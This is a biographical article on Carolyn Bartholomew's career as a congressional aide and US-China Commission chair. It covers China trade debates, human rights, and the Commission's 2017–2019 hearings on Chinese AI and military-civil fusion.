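# Carolyn Bartholomew: from congressional aide to chair of the US-China Commission

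## Education, work in Congress and the creation of the Commission

Carolyn Bartholomew is an American lawyer and former congressional aide who served on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for twenty consecutive report cycles, from 2004 to 2023. Each cycle is a year of hearings, research and travel that ends in a report to Congress. Congress created the twelve-member Commission in October 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. Before joining it, Bartholomew worked for Nancy Pelosi, the San Francisco Democrat who spent the 1990s fighting successive presidents over human rights in China and later became Speaker of the House.

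Bartholomew's name comes up in debates on AI policy because of the Commission. While she served on it, the Commission began to examine China's AI industry and its military uses. In 2024, when Bartholomew was no longer a commissioner, the Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across all cognitive tasks.

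### Education and posts in Congress

Bartholomew studied law at Georgetown and belongs to the California bar. She also has a bachelor's degree from the University of Minnesota and a master's in anthropology from Duke. *Carolyn Bartholomew, Chair*, a biography published by Radio Free Asia, whose board she joined in 2021, does not give the years of her degrees or her posts in Congress.

Bartholomew was a legislative assistant to Bill Richardson, a New Mexico Democrat, at some point during his time in the House, which ran from 1983 to early 1997. By June 1997 she was working for Pelosi. The Congressional Directory (1997), the official handbook of members and their offices, lists her as legislative director, the aide who manages a member's work on bills and votes. Payroll data in *Rep. Nancy Pelosi (D-California, 11th)*, a page from LegiStorm's commercial database of congressional salaries, show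 her with the same title in the last quarter of 2000, and LegiStorm still lists her in that job in the summer of 2001.

Bartholomew's time as Pelosi's chief of staff is harder to date, because another aide, Judy Lemons, is also described as holding that title. The House historian's oral history page, *Judy Lemons*, says she was chief of staff for the thirteen years after Pelosi's election in June 1987, which would end in 2000, and that she retired in 2002. Frontline's *Judy Lemons*, an interview recorded for the PBS documentary series in November 2021, gives her the title from 1987 to 2002. The 1997 directory and the 2000 and 2001 payrolls list her as "administrative assistant", which was long the customary House title for the person who ran a member's office, so both accounts are compatible with the payroll. Lemons ran the office, and Bartholomew was in charge of its legislative work.

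Bartholomew took over as chief of staff around 2002. LegiStorm's payroll records list her as "Chief of Staff/Counsel" for July to September of that year. The Congressional Directory (2002), dated October, still lists Lemons as administrative assistant and Bartholomew as legislative director, but the payroll is probably more reliable, since a directory entry can easily go out of date. If the payroll is right, she became chief of staff between the autumn of 2001 and the summer of 2002 and kept the post until 1 May 2003, when her entries on the office's payroll end.

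Two days before that, on 29 April 2003, the House recorded an appointment to the Commission. The Congressional Record's 2003 index lists it under Nancy Pelosi but does not name the appointee. The timing fits Bartholomew, whose first report cycle was 2004.

Bartholomew was also a professional staff member of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, but the dates are uncertain. Pelosi was the committee's senior Democrat in December 2001, when the Congressional Directory's *Select and Special Committees of the House* (2001) listed her first among its minority members. By then Bartholomew's pay from Pelosi's own office had fallen from about $25,000 in the last quarter of 2000 to about $8,300 in the third quarter of 2001, though her title had not changed. A second salary from a committee would explain the drop, but a year-end bonus in the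 earlier figure might also explain it. LegiStorm cautions that its totals can leave out some of the pay of aides who work for several offices.

### The dispute over China's trade status

Through the 1990s, the work of Pelosi's office on China centered on most-favored-nation (MFN) status, which, despite its name, is the ordinary tariff treatment that the United States gives most trading partners. China's status had to be renewed every year, and the Trade Act of 1974 required the president to decide on renewal by early June. Without renewal, Chinese exports would have faced the steep tariffs of the Smoot-Hawley era in the early 1930s, as Brookings' *30 years after Tiananmen Square* explains. The deadline gave Beijing's critics in Congress a yearly chance to ask for something in return for renewal.

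In June 1989, the Chinese army killed pro-democracy demonstrators around Tiananmen Square. Pelosi first responded with a bill to extend the visas of Chinese students in the United States, many of whom feared reprisals at home. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, and Congress narrowly failed to override him, according to *Clinton's China Thorn*, Matthew Rees's 1996 profile of Pelosi in the Washington Examiner. The next issue was China's most-favored-nation (MFN) trade status. Technical problems kept Congress from acting on it until 1991, Brookings notes, and by then two approaches were competing.

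Gerald Solomon, a New York Republican, proposed a resolution of disapproval, which would have revoked China's MFN status outright. Pelosi and George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, instead proposed a bill that tied renewal to China's conduct on human rights, trade and the spread of weapons. Supporters presented these conditions as the reasonable alternative to Solomon's resolution, according to a later account from Dui Hua, a human rights organization. The account's writer had testified to Congress on MFN and human rights six times by June 1993. The bill could attract members who disliked Beijing's conduct but did not want to cut off trade, and its supporters ranged from liberal Democrats to conservative Republicans.

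Both houses passed the 1991 bill setting the conditions, but Bush vetoed it. The House reached the two-thirds majority required in each house to override the veto, but the Senate fell narrowly short. Congress passed a similar bill in 1992, which Bush also vetoed, and the Senate again failed to override after the House had done so.

Bill Clinton's election in November 1992 seemed to remove the obstacle, since he had attacked Bush during the campaign for being soft on China. In April 1993 Pelosi and Mitchell introduced a new bill with strict conditions. Clinton instead issued an executive order that renewed MFN for a year and required "significant progress" on human rights before the next renewal. According to Dui Hua, China was to release and account for political prisoners, let its people listen to international broadcasts and open its prisons to humanitarian organizations. An executive order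 constrains a president less than a statute does, because the president can abandon it. Pelosi nonetheless welcomed the order at the time as "a very bold and historic move".

A year later Clinton renewed MFN anyway. The Washington Examiner reported that he told Pelosi in a fifty-minute telephone call that he was "delinking" trade from human rights. Pelosi concluded that Beijing no longer had reason to take presidential statements about democratic freedoms seriously. Because Congress could not enact conditions and Clinton would not enforce his own, she moved closer to Solomon's position. In *Rep. Pelosi 5/21 Remarks on MFN for China*, a statement from one of the later renewal fights, she and the Virginia Republican Frank Wolf presented a coalition that wanted Congress to revoke MFN. She called the administration's policy of "constructive engagement" unsustainable on grounds of trade, the proliferation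 of weapons of mass destruction, and human rights.

The opponents of renewal kept losing. Lemons recalled in the Frontline interview that after losing an MFN vote, Pelosi would immediately start writing thank-you letters to every member who had voted with her.

The last round concerned permanent normal trade relations (PNTR), the same tariff treatment without yearly renewal. Congress had renamed MFN "normal trade relations" in 1998. The Clinton administration wanted PNTR as China prepared to enter the World Trade Organization. Pelosi spoke against it in the House on 9 May 2000, in remarks that *Pelosi Challenges Clinton Administration Claims on China Trade* (2000) reproduces. Her argument that day was largely commercial. She said that American officials claimed China had agreed to take US wheat from every region, while China's trade representative said Beijing had conceded only a theoretical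 opportunity to export grain. The request for PNTR therefore rested, she argued, on "broken promises, not proven performance". Congress approved PNTR later that year, ending the annual vote.

These bills, speeches and votes were all Pelosi's, and Bartholomew's part in them is much less clear. In the first years, according to the oral history *Judy Lemons*, Lemons oversaw the office's response to Tiananmen. In December 1996 Rees wrote in the Washington Examiner that Pelosi's China aide was on a month-long mission in Asia with the China aide of Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican senator. Rees did not name Pelosi's aide, who may have been Bartholomew. The firmer evidence starts with the directory of June 1997. From then on she was legislative director, and her job would have covered the last MFN votes and the fight over PNTR. She also took part in a roundtable for congressional staff on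 Asian politics and security at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy institute.

Bartholomew's job title is evidence of her responsibilities, but it doesn't establish which arguments she drafted or whether she agreed with all of them. Her specialties in US-China relations, however, are trade, human rights and the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, the same three grounds on which Pelosi opposed renewal.

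### Foreign aid and AIDS

Bartholomew's work on foreign aid is better documented. Pelosi was the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations subcommittee for foreign operations, which writes the yearly foreign aid bill, and Bartholomew worked for both Pelosi's own office and the subcommittee's Democratic minority. In a House speech on 4 September 1997, Sonny Callahan, an Alabama Republican, thanked those who had helped draft that year's bill. *Thanking Colleagues and Staff* (1997), in the Congressional Record, shows that he named Bartholomew directly after Pelosi and one other aide. The thanks were a courtesy, but they came from the other party and link her by name to a particular bill.

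She also worked on setting up and funding global AIDS programs, and in 1999 she joined the first presidential delegation to Africa to examine the effects of HIV/AIDS on children. President Clinton had ordered the mission on World AIDS Day, 1 December 1998. Sandra Thurman, the director of the Office of National AIDS Policy, led it through Zambia, Uganda and South Africa from 27 March to 5 April 1999. The White House (1999) report, published in July, lists eighteen participants. Three were members of Congress, and four were congressional aides, from the offices of Pelosi, the Republican senators Orrin Hatch and Jesse Helms, and the Democratic senator Edward Kennedy. The report lists Bartholomew both as Pelosi's legislative director and as minority staff of the foreign operations subcommittee.

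The delegation met presidents, ministers, doctors and orphaned children, and visited local programs that cared for the children. Its report found that AIDS had killed 12 million people in sub-Saharan Africa in a decade, a quarter of them children, and projected that 40 million children would lose one or both parents to the disease over the next ten years. It also found that HIV rates in Uganda's cities had halved after the government took up the problem early, and that supporting families who took in orphans cost a small fraction of what orphanages did. The report described Bernadette Nakayima, a Ugandan grandmother who had lost ten of her eleven adult children and was raising 35 grandchildren with the help of loans from a village bank.

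The administration then proposed an additional $100 million for the global fight against AIDS in the 2000 fiscal year, including $48 million to contain the pandemic. According to the White House report, the plan came from recommendations by the members of the mission and a working group of government agencies. The report does not separate each participant's advice, so the extent of Bartholomew's contribution is unknown. She could also influence the outcome through her post on the subcommittee, because Congress had to approve money for AIDS programs abroad in its spending bills.

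### The creation of the Commission

PNTR ended Congress's annual review of China's conduct. To win over skeptics, its backers offered two new bodies. One was the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which monitors human rights; Nancy Pelosi's office credits her with helping to secure it. The other was the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress established on 30 October 2000 through the Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law. This commission took over the staff and premises of an earlier commission on the trade deficit.

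The Commission's mandate resembles the old MFN coalition's list of complaints. It covers weapons proliferation, China's compliance with World Trade Organization rules and Chinese restrictions on speech and information, along with energy, US capital markets, transfers of economic activity, regional security and bilateral programs. Congress, which had once voted every year on China's tariff status, would now receive an annual report on how trade with China affected American security.

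The majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each choose three of the twelve commissioners, so both parties always have a say. Commissioners serve two-year terms and can be reappointed without limit, which allowed one person to stay for two decades. They need expertise in national security and US-China relations and may not be sitting members of Congress. Leaders often choose people they know. Jonathan Stivers, whom LegiStorm lists as senior legislative assistant in Pelosi's office in 2000, also later became a commissioner. The members elect a chairman and a vice chairman from among themselves for each cycle, and Bartholomew would hold these offices many times.

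For each report, the Commission chooses its subjects and then holds public hearings, where commissioners question government officials, military officers, academics and people from industry. About twenty staff members do research for the commissioners, and the Commission also pays outside specialists for studies. It can request information from the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and other agencies. The Commission uses the testimony and research to write chapters with findings and a list of recommendations, on which each commissioner has one vote. The report is due in Congress by 1 December. The Commission held its first hearing, on trade, on 14 June 2001 and issued its first report in 2002. In 2003 it issued seven research papers and no annual report.

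Congress has no duty to act on any of the recommendations. A member can turn one into a bill, which then needs the approval of both houses and the president's signature, like any other bill.

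## Twenty report cycles at the Commission: trade, human rights and security

Nancy Pelosi, then the House Democratic leader, appointed Bartholomew to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2003, according to the press release *U.S.-China Commission elects new Chairman and Vice Chairman* (2009). The Commission's *Former Commission Members*, which lists members by report cycle, shows her as chairman six times, vice chairman six times and an ordinary member eight times. Her Radio Free Asia biography mentions only five terms as chair.

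| Report cycle | Bartholomew's office | Held the other office |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Vice chairman | Larry Wortzel |
| 2007 | Chairman | Daniel Blumenthal |
| 2008 | Vice chairman | Larry Wortzel |
| 2009 | Chairman | Larry Wortzel |
| 2010 | Vice chairman | Daniel Slane |
| 2016 | Vice chairman | Dennis Shea |
| 2017 | Chairman | Dennis Shea |
| 2018 | Vice chairman | Robin Cleveland |
| 2019 | Chairman | Robin Cleveland |
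| 2020 | Vice chairman | Robin Cleveland |
| 2021 | Chairman | Robin Cleveland |
| 2023 | Chairman | Alex Wong |

Bartholomew was an ordinary member in 2004 and 2005, from 2011 to 2015, and in 2022. She moved back and forth between chair and vice chair because the Commission alternates the two offices each year between Democratic and Republican appointees. Michael Wessel, a commissioner in every cycle from 2002 to 2024, is the only person on the list who served longer.

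The chairman opens hearings and presents the annual report, and much of what Bartholomew said in that role was the agreed view of the Commission's twelve members. Her own opinions are clearest where she spoke in the first person or said she was speaking for herself.

### Internet censorship

On 16 June 2004, Bartholomew helped present that year's report to the House Armed Services Committee. In *Statement of Carolyn Bartholomew* (2004), she told the committee that China had a "pattern of promises made and promises broken" on trade, weapons proliferation and human rights. Pelosi had used almost the same phrase about trade in 2000. Bartholomew asked why Beijing was not using its leverage over North Korea, and warned that China's need for oil was drawing it toward Iran and Sudan. The report made nearly 40 recommendations, including a fresh assessment of US policy on China-Taiwan relations.

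Her fullest statement on human rights in these early years was about the internet. On 1 February 2006, as acting chairman, she briefed the Congressional Human Rights Caucus, a group of House members. She began by saying that President Bush had named at least half a dozen countries without freedom in his State of the Union address the night before, and she called his omission of China "frankly, glaring".

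*Statement of Carolyn Bartholomew* (2006) describes how China's internet censorship worked. Routers disrupted access to particular websites, and software cut connections to pages that contained sensitive words. Internet providers had to keep personal data on their subscribers and hire moderators to check what people posted. Burdensome licensing rules for internet cafes and harsh but selective punishment encouraged people to censor themselves. The authorities concentrated on material in Chinese, so foreigners noticed little of the censorship. China also supplied internet service to North Korea and Uzbekistan, through which it could export its filters.

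Bartholomew argued that the censorship was a security problem for the United States as well as a human rights problem. Chinese censors quickly removed criticism of their own government but rarely touched attacks on the United States or Japan, and the one-sided public opinion that resulted could lead to miscalculation in a crisis. She repeated the point that August, citing China's seizure of an American spy plane in April 2001 as an example of such a crisis. She presented this as a risk and did not show that online opinion had changed Beijing's conduct in that crisis or any other. The argument brought censorship within the remit of a commission on economics and security.

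She also criticized American companies. A search for "democracy movement" on Google's new Chinese site that morning had omitted BBC and Voice of America stories that appeared on Google.com. She concluded that "China may change the Internet more than the Internet will change China".

She then put forward three recommendations from the Commission's 2005 report. Congress should give more money to the anti-censorship work of the Broadcasting Board of Governors, which oversaw US international broadcasting. Congress should also bar American companies from handing over information about Chinese users unless the Chinese government took formal legal action, and create an office in the executive branch to plan a response to state censorship. She was still critical of company practice in late 2007, when she presented her first report as chair and said that some US technology companies had supplied hardware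 and software for China's censorship and propaganda systems.

### Trade and the case against Beijing's American partners

Bartholomew gave the broadest account of her views in *China*, a speech to the Commonwealth Club of California in San Francisco on 15 August 2006. She said she had followed US-China policy for seventeen years, which dates her interest to 1989, the year of the Tiananmen killings. The first firm record of her job with Pelosi is from 1997.

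In the speech, Bartholomew returned to the argument over permanent normal trade relations. Supporters of China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) had promised that political reform would follow economic reform. Five years after entry, she said, China was still an authoritarian state run by central planners. She said the Business Roundtable, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business lobbies had "oversold, at best, and mischaracterized, at worst" the case for admission. She acknowledged that growth had lifted an estimated 200 million Chinese people out of poverty.

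Much of her case on trade concerned China's currency. Chinese exporters earned dollars, and the central bank bought those dollars with renminbi and invested them in American bonds. The purchases held the exchange rate at about eight renminbi to the dollar. Without them, America's large trade deficit would have pushed the dollar down against the renminbi, making Chinese goods more expensive for Americans and American goods cheaper in China. Economists' estimates of the resulting price advantage ranged from 15 to 40 percent. The US deficit with China grew from $3 billion in 1989 to $202 billion in 2005.

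In Bartholomew's account, large American companies gained from trade with China because they could move production there, and large retailers gained by selling subsidized imports at higher margins. Small manufacturers could do neither and lost out. At a hearing in Michigan, the Commission had found makers of car parts and tools "in desperate shape", and analysts expected only 100 of the 800 parts manufacturers operating in 2000 to survive until 2010. She argued that ordinary Chinese people lost too, because their government steered investment into exports and away from farming and hospitals. She said that US multinationals had come to identify more with Beijing than with Washington, and she criticized both the Clinton and Bush administrations for settling for talk at the urging of big business.

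Bartholomew did not accept every alarming claim about China's economic power. She disputed the argument that the United States could no longer risk offending its creditor. China held only an estimated 6.7 percent of publicly held US debt, she said, and dumping those bonds would reduce the value of the rest of its holdings. She also argued that the United States was China's best customer, and that China needed the trade more.

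In the same speech, she often began her security arguments with a commercial deal. The state-owned oil company CNOOC had tried to buy Unocal, a California energy company, before withdrawing its offer. She objected that the deal relied on heavily subsidized state loans and would have given Beijing control of natural gas that Japan and South Korea depended on. Unocal also owned the last US source of rare earth minerals, which go into the magnets of precision-guided bombs. She said that in Sudan, where China had invested at least $4 billion, Beijing used military equipment, money and its UN Security Council votes to shield a government that was committing genocide in Darfur.

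Three months later she helped present the 2006 report. *Statement of Vice Chairman Carolyn Bartholomew* (2006) is more measured and includes her best evidence on piracy. Chinese officials had told the commissioners that they could not control counterfeiting, yet they had prevented any counterfeiting of the logos for the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Bartholomew called this a "stark contradiction". The contrast suggests that enforcement depended at least partly on what the government chose to protect, although a few new logos are easier to police than a whole country's trade in software and films.

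The 2006 report also set benchmarks for judging whether China was a "responsible stakeholder", a phrase from Robert Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state. Zoellick meant that China should take on responsibilities to match its power. Bartholomew said China was failing the test on "critical issue after critical issue".

### The 2007 report

Bartholomew was chairman for the 2007 cycle. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Executive Summary* (2007) adopts "a broad interpretation" of national security that includes the economic health and industrial base of the United States. Under that interpretation, the Commission could properly examine a failing car parts supplier, because the armed forces relied on the same engineering skills.

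In *Opening statement of Chairman, Carolyn Bartholomew*, given at the report's release, Bartholomew credited China with helping to reach an agreement on dismantling North Korea's nuclear weapons production, agreeing to send engineers to the UN peacekeeping mission in Sudan, and showing interest in stricter export controls. But she said economic reform had reversed. Beijing had listed a dozen industries, including steel, shipping and telecommunications, that it would keep under central control and ownership. She expected these industries to receive tax cuts and cheap loans that would make them unfair competitors abroad.

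The Commission had urged formal WTO complaints over China's failure to stop piracy and over its export subsidies. Both complaints were before the WTO by the time of the 2007 report. Bartholomew called this a development the Commission had "advocated in the past", without claiming credit for it.

Her other main security concern in 2007 was the Chinese military. In March she opened a hearing on its modernization, according to *Opening Statement of Carolyn Bartholomew* (2007). At the report's release, she spoke of China's growing ability to destroy satellites and attack American computer networks. Blumenthal, her vice chairman, linked the two threats, saying that US forces depended on satellites and computers far more than other countries' forces did.

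The commissioners unanimously elected her chairman again for 2009, and planned a first hearing on China's role in the global recession. She seems to have testified little in Congress as chairman. The Commission's list of commissioners' testimony has entries for her in 2004, 2005, 2006 and 2012, but none in 2007 or 2009.

### Africa

Bartholomew had been interested in Africa since she worked on AIDS as a congressional aide. In *Testimony of Carolyn Bartholomew* (2005), given to a House subcommittee that July, she recalled working with the subcommittee's leaders on human rights when she was on the House staff. She returned to the subcommittee on 29 March 2012. This time, in *Testimony of Carolyn Bartholomew* (2012), she said that the views were her own and that she had spent several decades working on human rights in China and Tibet.

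Her main objection was to aid without political conditions. Western donors were trying to tie aid to transparency and good government, and Chinese money gave corrupt leaders a way around those conditions. China did ask for diplomatic loyalty on Taiwan and Tibet. It also supplied 25 percent of sub-Saharan Africa's arms imports from 2006 to 2010, more than any other country, according to figures she cited from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

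The Commission's staff had investigated one group of investors in detail, starting with their projects in Angola. A handful of people controlled more than thirty companies from one Hong Kong address, 88 Queensway, and financed public works in exchange for natural resources. In Tanzania, one project evicted 1,300 families and paid them half the value of their homes, and the investors then abandoned the project. In Guinea, a company from the group signed a deal with the mining minister twelve days after soldiers had killed 150 people at a peaceful protest. Several of the group's key people had links to Chinese state companies, but Bartholomew said the group's ownership structure made it impossible to know whether the government was behind it.

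She also criticized the new African Union headquarters in Addis Ababa, a $200 million gift from China. Chinese architects had designed it and Chinese laborers had done much of the building, so local workers lost the wages and the chance to learn. She urged Congress to recommit the United States to a strong presence in Africa, and warned that the country would otherwise keep losing ground to China there.

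### The 2019 report

By 2019 Bartholomew was chairman for the fourth time. All twelve commissioners approved that year's report and its 38 recommendations, and she presented it on 14 November. In *Opening Statement of Carolyn Bartholomew* (2019), she said the Chinese government wanted to change the international order and offered its political system as superior to democracy. "Never before has China been so open in its military ambitions," she said. She added that questions remained about China's capabilities, and that Xi Jinping doubted whether his forces could defeat a modern opponent in the near term.

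The threat in space that she had raised in 2007 had grown. China now had weapons that could target nearly every class of American satellite, and its commercial space companies threatened to hollow out another part of US industry. The Commission recommended a new national space strategy. It also asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies, on how China and Russia were competing with the United States and what a war against both would mean for NATO. Such estimates are usually secret, so it is hard for the public to know whether the agencies acted on the request.

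Hong Kong had seen mass protests since June. Bartholomew said that Beijing's suppression of demands for accountable government made "a mockery" of its promise of "one country, two systems", under which the city was to keep limited autonomy. Events there had made Taiwan, already under heavy diplomatic, economic and military pressure, more fearful of Beijing's intentions. She also said she could not "stand here today without condemning" Beijing's actions in Xinjiang, the region in western China where the government was holding Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps. She called those actions a campaign of "cultural extermination".

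In the report, the Commission also stopped calling Xi "president", a title that Bartholomew said he had not earned and that lent "a veneer of democratic legitimacy" to his rule. It would instead call him "General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party", the office from which his authority came. Bartholomew, who had complained in 2006 that trade had failed to bring political freedom to China, now said that any "flickers of political opening" had been "firmly extinguished".

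As chairman, she returned to the contest between political systems in January 2021. In *Opening Statement for Chairman Bartholomew* (2021), she told an online hearing that the Chinese Communist Party was using its centenary to promote a story of China's inevitable rise and the West's inevitable decline.

### Is the Commission one-sided?

The Commission arguably leans toward a hawkish view of China. A body set up to look for security risks in trade will find more risks than benefits. The Commission also did not always hear from the companies that gained most from the relationship with China. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler all declined to testify at the Michigan hearing in 2006. Bartholomew said they feared losing privileges in China if they criticized its government, but the commissioners still did not hear their side.

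The Commission is bipartisan, and its members mostly agree. They approved the 2004, 2006, 2007, 2008 and 2019 reports unanimously, and the 2005 report by 11 votes to 1. Bartholomew said in 2006 that unanimity among six Democrats and six Republicans reflected a spirit of cooperation and the seriousness of the challenges from China. Blumenthal called the unanimity "unusual in Washington".

This answers a charge of party bias better than a charge of hawkishness. The coalition against Beijing in the 1990s had also been bipartisan, so members from both parties could agree because they shared the same leaning. The favorable findings in the 2007 report and the commissioners' trips to meet Chinese officials, scholars and business leaders are better evidence of balance.

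The Commission's trips to China stopped after 2019, when the commissioners went to Beijing and Hong Kong, and resumed in July 2026, as Wu (2026) reported in *US party heads to China to examine national security implications* for the South China Morning Post. "We are not travelling to reset the relationship. We are travelling to understand it," said Randall Schriver, the chairman by then.

### Outside boards and Radio Free Asia

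Bartholomew held other posts while she was at the Commission. *Carolyn Bartholomew*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Citizendium, lists her as chairman of the Commission, executive director of the Basic Education Coalition, and a director of Kaiser Aluminum, an American metals company. The United Steelworkers union had designated her for the Kaiser seat. The union's members and the company both had a stake in competition from Chinese metal producers, so the seat gave her a connection to the manufacturers she defended and a possible interest in the outcome. In 2006, another commissioner was a former president of the steelworkers' union.

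In September 2021, during her fifth term as chairman, she joined the board of Radio Free Asia, a private corporation funded by Congress that broadcast news to China and other closed countries. She later became the board's chair. In 2006, she had asked Congress for more money for the Broadcasting Board of Governors, the agency that supplied Radio Free Asia's federal grant and was later renamed the US Agency for Global Media.

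The agency terminated the grant in March 2025. In Radio Free Asia's *RFA President*, the broadcaster's president, Bay Fang, called the decision "a reward to dictators and despots" and promised to challenge it. Fang said nearly 60 million people used the service every week. Axios' *Radio Free Asia suspends editorial operations amid funding cuts, government shutdown* reported that the Trump administration presented its cuts to international broadcasters as a way to reduce government spending, though some Republicans objected.

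Radio Free Asia put most of its staff on unpaid leave that month, and layoffs and furloughs eventually cut its editorial staff by more than 90 percent. A federal court in Washington issued a preliminary injunction that helped it keep operating, and the agency appealed. The Uyghur and Tibetan services were the first to stop. A government shutdown then delayed money for the new fiscal year, and on 31 October 2025 Radio Free Asia stopped producing news for the first time in its 29 years.

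In Radio Free Asia's *RFA suspends remaining editorial operations amid funding uncertainty*, Fang said the organization would formally lay off its furloughed staff and begin closing its overseas bureaus, in the hope of rebuilding if funding returned. By then, Chinese state radio had added dozens of Radio Free Asia's former frequencies, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Axios.

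## How artificial intelligence came onto the Commission's agenda

Artificial intelligence was on the Commission's agenda by early 2017, when Bartholomew was chairman for the first time since 2009. On 23 February that year, Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, testified to the commissioners on unmanned systems and military AI. She judged that China could compete with the United States in AI or even leapfrog it.

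Three weeks later, on 16 March, the Commission held a hearing on computing, robotics and biotechnology. Two other commissioners, Katherine Tobin and Daniel Slane, presided, and the transcript, *China's Pursuit of Next Frontier Tech* (2017), shows that neither mentioned AI in their opening remarks. Tobin said that Beijing favored domestic firms, kept foreign competitors out, and aimed to replace foreign technology first at home and then abroad. Her main example was supercomputing, where China owned the two fastest machines in the world. Addison Snell, a market analyst, testified that the faster of the two could do 93 million billion calculations per second, while the best three American machines could do between 14 and 18 million billion. Slane said that Chinese dominance was "not a foregone conclusion", and American buyers still accounted for nearly half of world spending on such computers.

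Bartholomew and her vice chairman, Dennis Shea, signed the letter that sent the hearing record to Congress in April. The letter said that computing, robotics and biotechnology would help China's technological and military development.

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national plan for AI. Under the plan, China's AI industry was to match the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. In 2019, when Bartholomew was chairman again, the Commission devoted a hearing panel entirely to AI.

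### The hearing of June 2019

The hearing took place in a Senate office building on 7 June 2019 and covered AI, new materials and new energy. Vice Chairman Robin Cleveland and Commissioner Thea Lee presided. Lee warned that continued American leadership in these technologies was "not guaranteed", according to the Commission's full record of the hearing, *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019).

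Cleveland spoke about military-civil fusion, China's policy of linking civilian companies and research to the development of its armed forces. She said military research had once driven new technology, but commercial products were increasingly at the leading edge. American universities and companies that worked with Chinese civilians therefore risked becoming "unwitting partners" of the Chinese military.

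The first witness, Jeffrey Ding, disputed that China was about to overtake the United States in AI. Ding led research on China at the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford and translated Chinese writing on AI for a weekly newsletter. He complained that people used "AI" for anything from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms, which made comparisons between countries meaningless. He separately compared what each country put into AI research and got out of it, how each did at different levels of the technology, and which branches of AI each was good at.

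| Ding's measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI patent applications later filed in other countries too | 32% | 4% |
| Citations of AI papers in 2016, compared with the world average | 83% above | 15% below |
| Share of the world's AI practitioners | 26% | 13% |
| Share of the world's AI experts | 41% | 2% |
| Share of open-source AI software with its main developers there | 66% | 13% |
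| Share of world funding for AI startups in 2017 | 38% | 48% |
| Facial recognition patents in 2017 | Under 150 | 900 |
| Military patents on autonomous or unmanned systems, 2003–2015 | Over 700 | Under 100 |

China led the world in AI patents and papers, but Ding thought those counts misleading. One econometric study had found that Chinese patent subsidies inflated the number of patents by more than 20 percent. He also distinguished between practitioners, who can apply existing AI packages to a problem, and experts, who do fundamental research. China had many practitioners but few experts. The figures on open-source software came from a Chinese government white paper, so Beijing's own analysts saw a weakness there.

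Ding's military patent figures are the least convincing. They stop in 2015, two years before China's national AI plan, and armed forces do not patent their most secret work. Ding conceded that patents were an imperfect measure but said that arms makers often patent the components of secret systems.

Roy Kamphausen, another commissioner, asked how Chinese scholars would counter Ding's argument. Ding answered that they tended to play down China's strengths. He then gave two arguments against his own view. A shift to chips designed for AI could let new competitors in, and China might put inventions to use faster than the country that made them.

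Ding advised against haste. He wanted Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given lawmakers technical advice until 1995, and he wanted the Defense Department to lend to risky startups that might otherwise turn to Chinese investors. He also said that supremacy over China should not be the only goal, because the United States had to guard against losing control of AI. When Commissioner Michael McDevitt asked about lessons from Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, Ding said that the United States might have overestimated Soviet technology. The reaction had produced the Pentagon's research agency, he said, but perhaps also a greater risk of miscalculation and war.

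### China's military plans

Kania, by then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, returned to testify about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Chinese strategists expected war to change from "informatized" to "intelligentized", with AI playing a larger part in command decisions as battles became faster and more complex. Their interest grew after March 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. They saw in the win what AI might do for a commander. In October 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the military should speed up its adoption of AI.

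She could cite institutions and projects as well as speeches. The PLA's Academy of Military Science had a new research institute with several hundred scientists and was recruiting more. The navy was working on autonomous submarines and the air force on drone swarms. By some estimates, state investment funds for military-civil fusion were reaching tens or even hundreds of billions, and a considerable part of that may have been going to AI.

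Xi had taken charge of a commission to promote military-civil fusion, and Kania took this as a sign that the policy had needed high-level pressure to overcome inertia. Some of the policy copied American practices, such as prize contests for inventors and close ties between universities and the defense industry. But she said that the search company Baidu and Tsinghua University were supporting the PLA in some cases, while some American institutions were unwilling to work with their own military.

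Two commissioners pressed Kania on the claim that the PLA aimed to surpass the American military. McDevitt had been looking for Xi's own words on the point, and Kenneth Lewis wanted her sources in writing. She cited remarks by Xi and by a general in charge of military technology, as well as a PLA textbook in which a latecomer seeks to pass the leader, "implicitly, the United States". This is good evidence of ambition, although the textbook does not name the rival. She was more cautious about results, saying that many projects were at an early stage and hard to evaluate, though she named hypersonic weapons and the use of machine learning on satellite images as real progress.

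James Talent, a former Republican senator on the Commission, asked whether Kania and Ding disagreed. Both said not necessarily. Helen Toner, the third witness, explained that Ding had studied China's current capabilities and Kania had studied its intentions. Toner said that China was plainly paying attention to AI, but that the indicators did not yet show significant success. Kania thought there was already substantial evidence of progress, and that China could have a major advantage in talent in ten or twenty years.

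### Openness and theft

Toner, who had spent much of 2018 in Beijing, was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had opened that January. She told the commissioners that AI did not fit well in the category of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses. Nuclear energy and rocketry belong in that category because military use is a major part of their purpose. She argued that AI was more like electricity, with uses in every part of the economy, only a small share of them military. A broad restriction on AI research would therefore mostly affect harmless work.

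Controls on AI research would also backfire, in Toner's view. AI researchers, including those at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, published nearly everything online, so laboratories built on each other's results. Controls would slow American laboratories and push mobile researchers to other countries. Toner borrowed a test from Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy. The case for controlling a technology is stronger if it is essential to the military, if few experts understand it, and if the United States and countries with similar controls are ahead in it. Toner said most AI research met none of these conditions.

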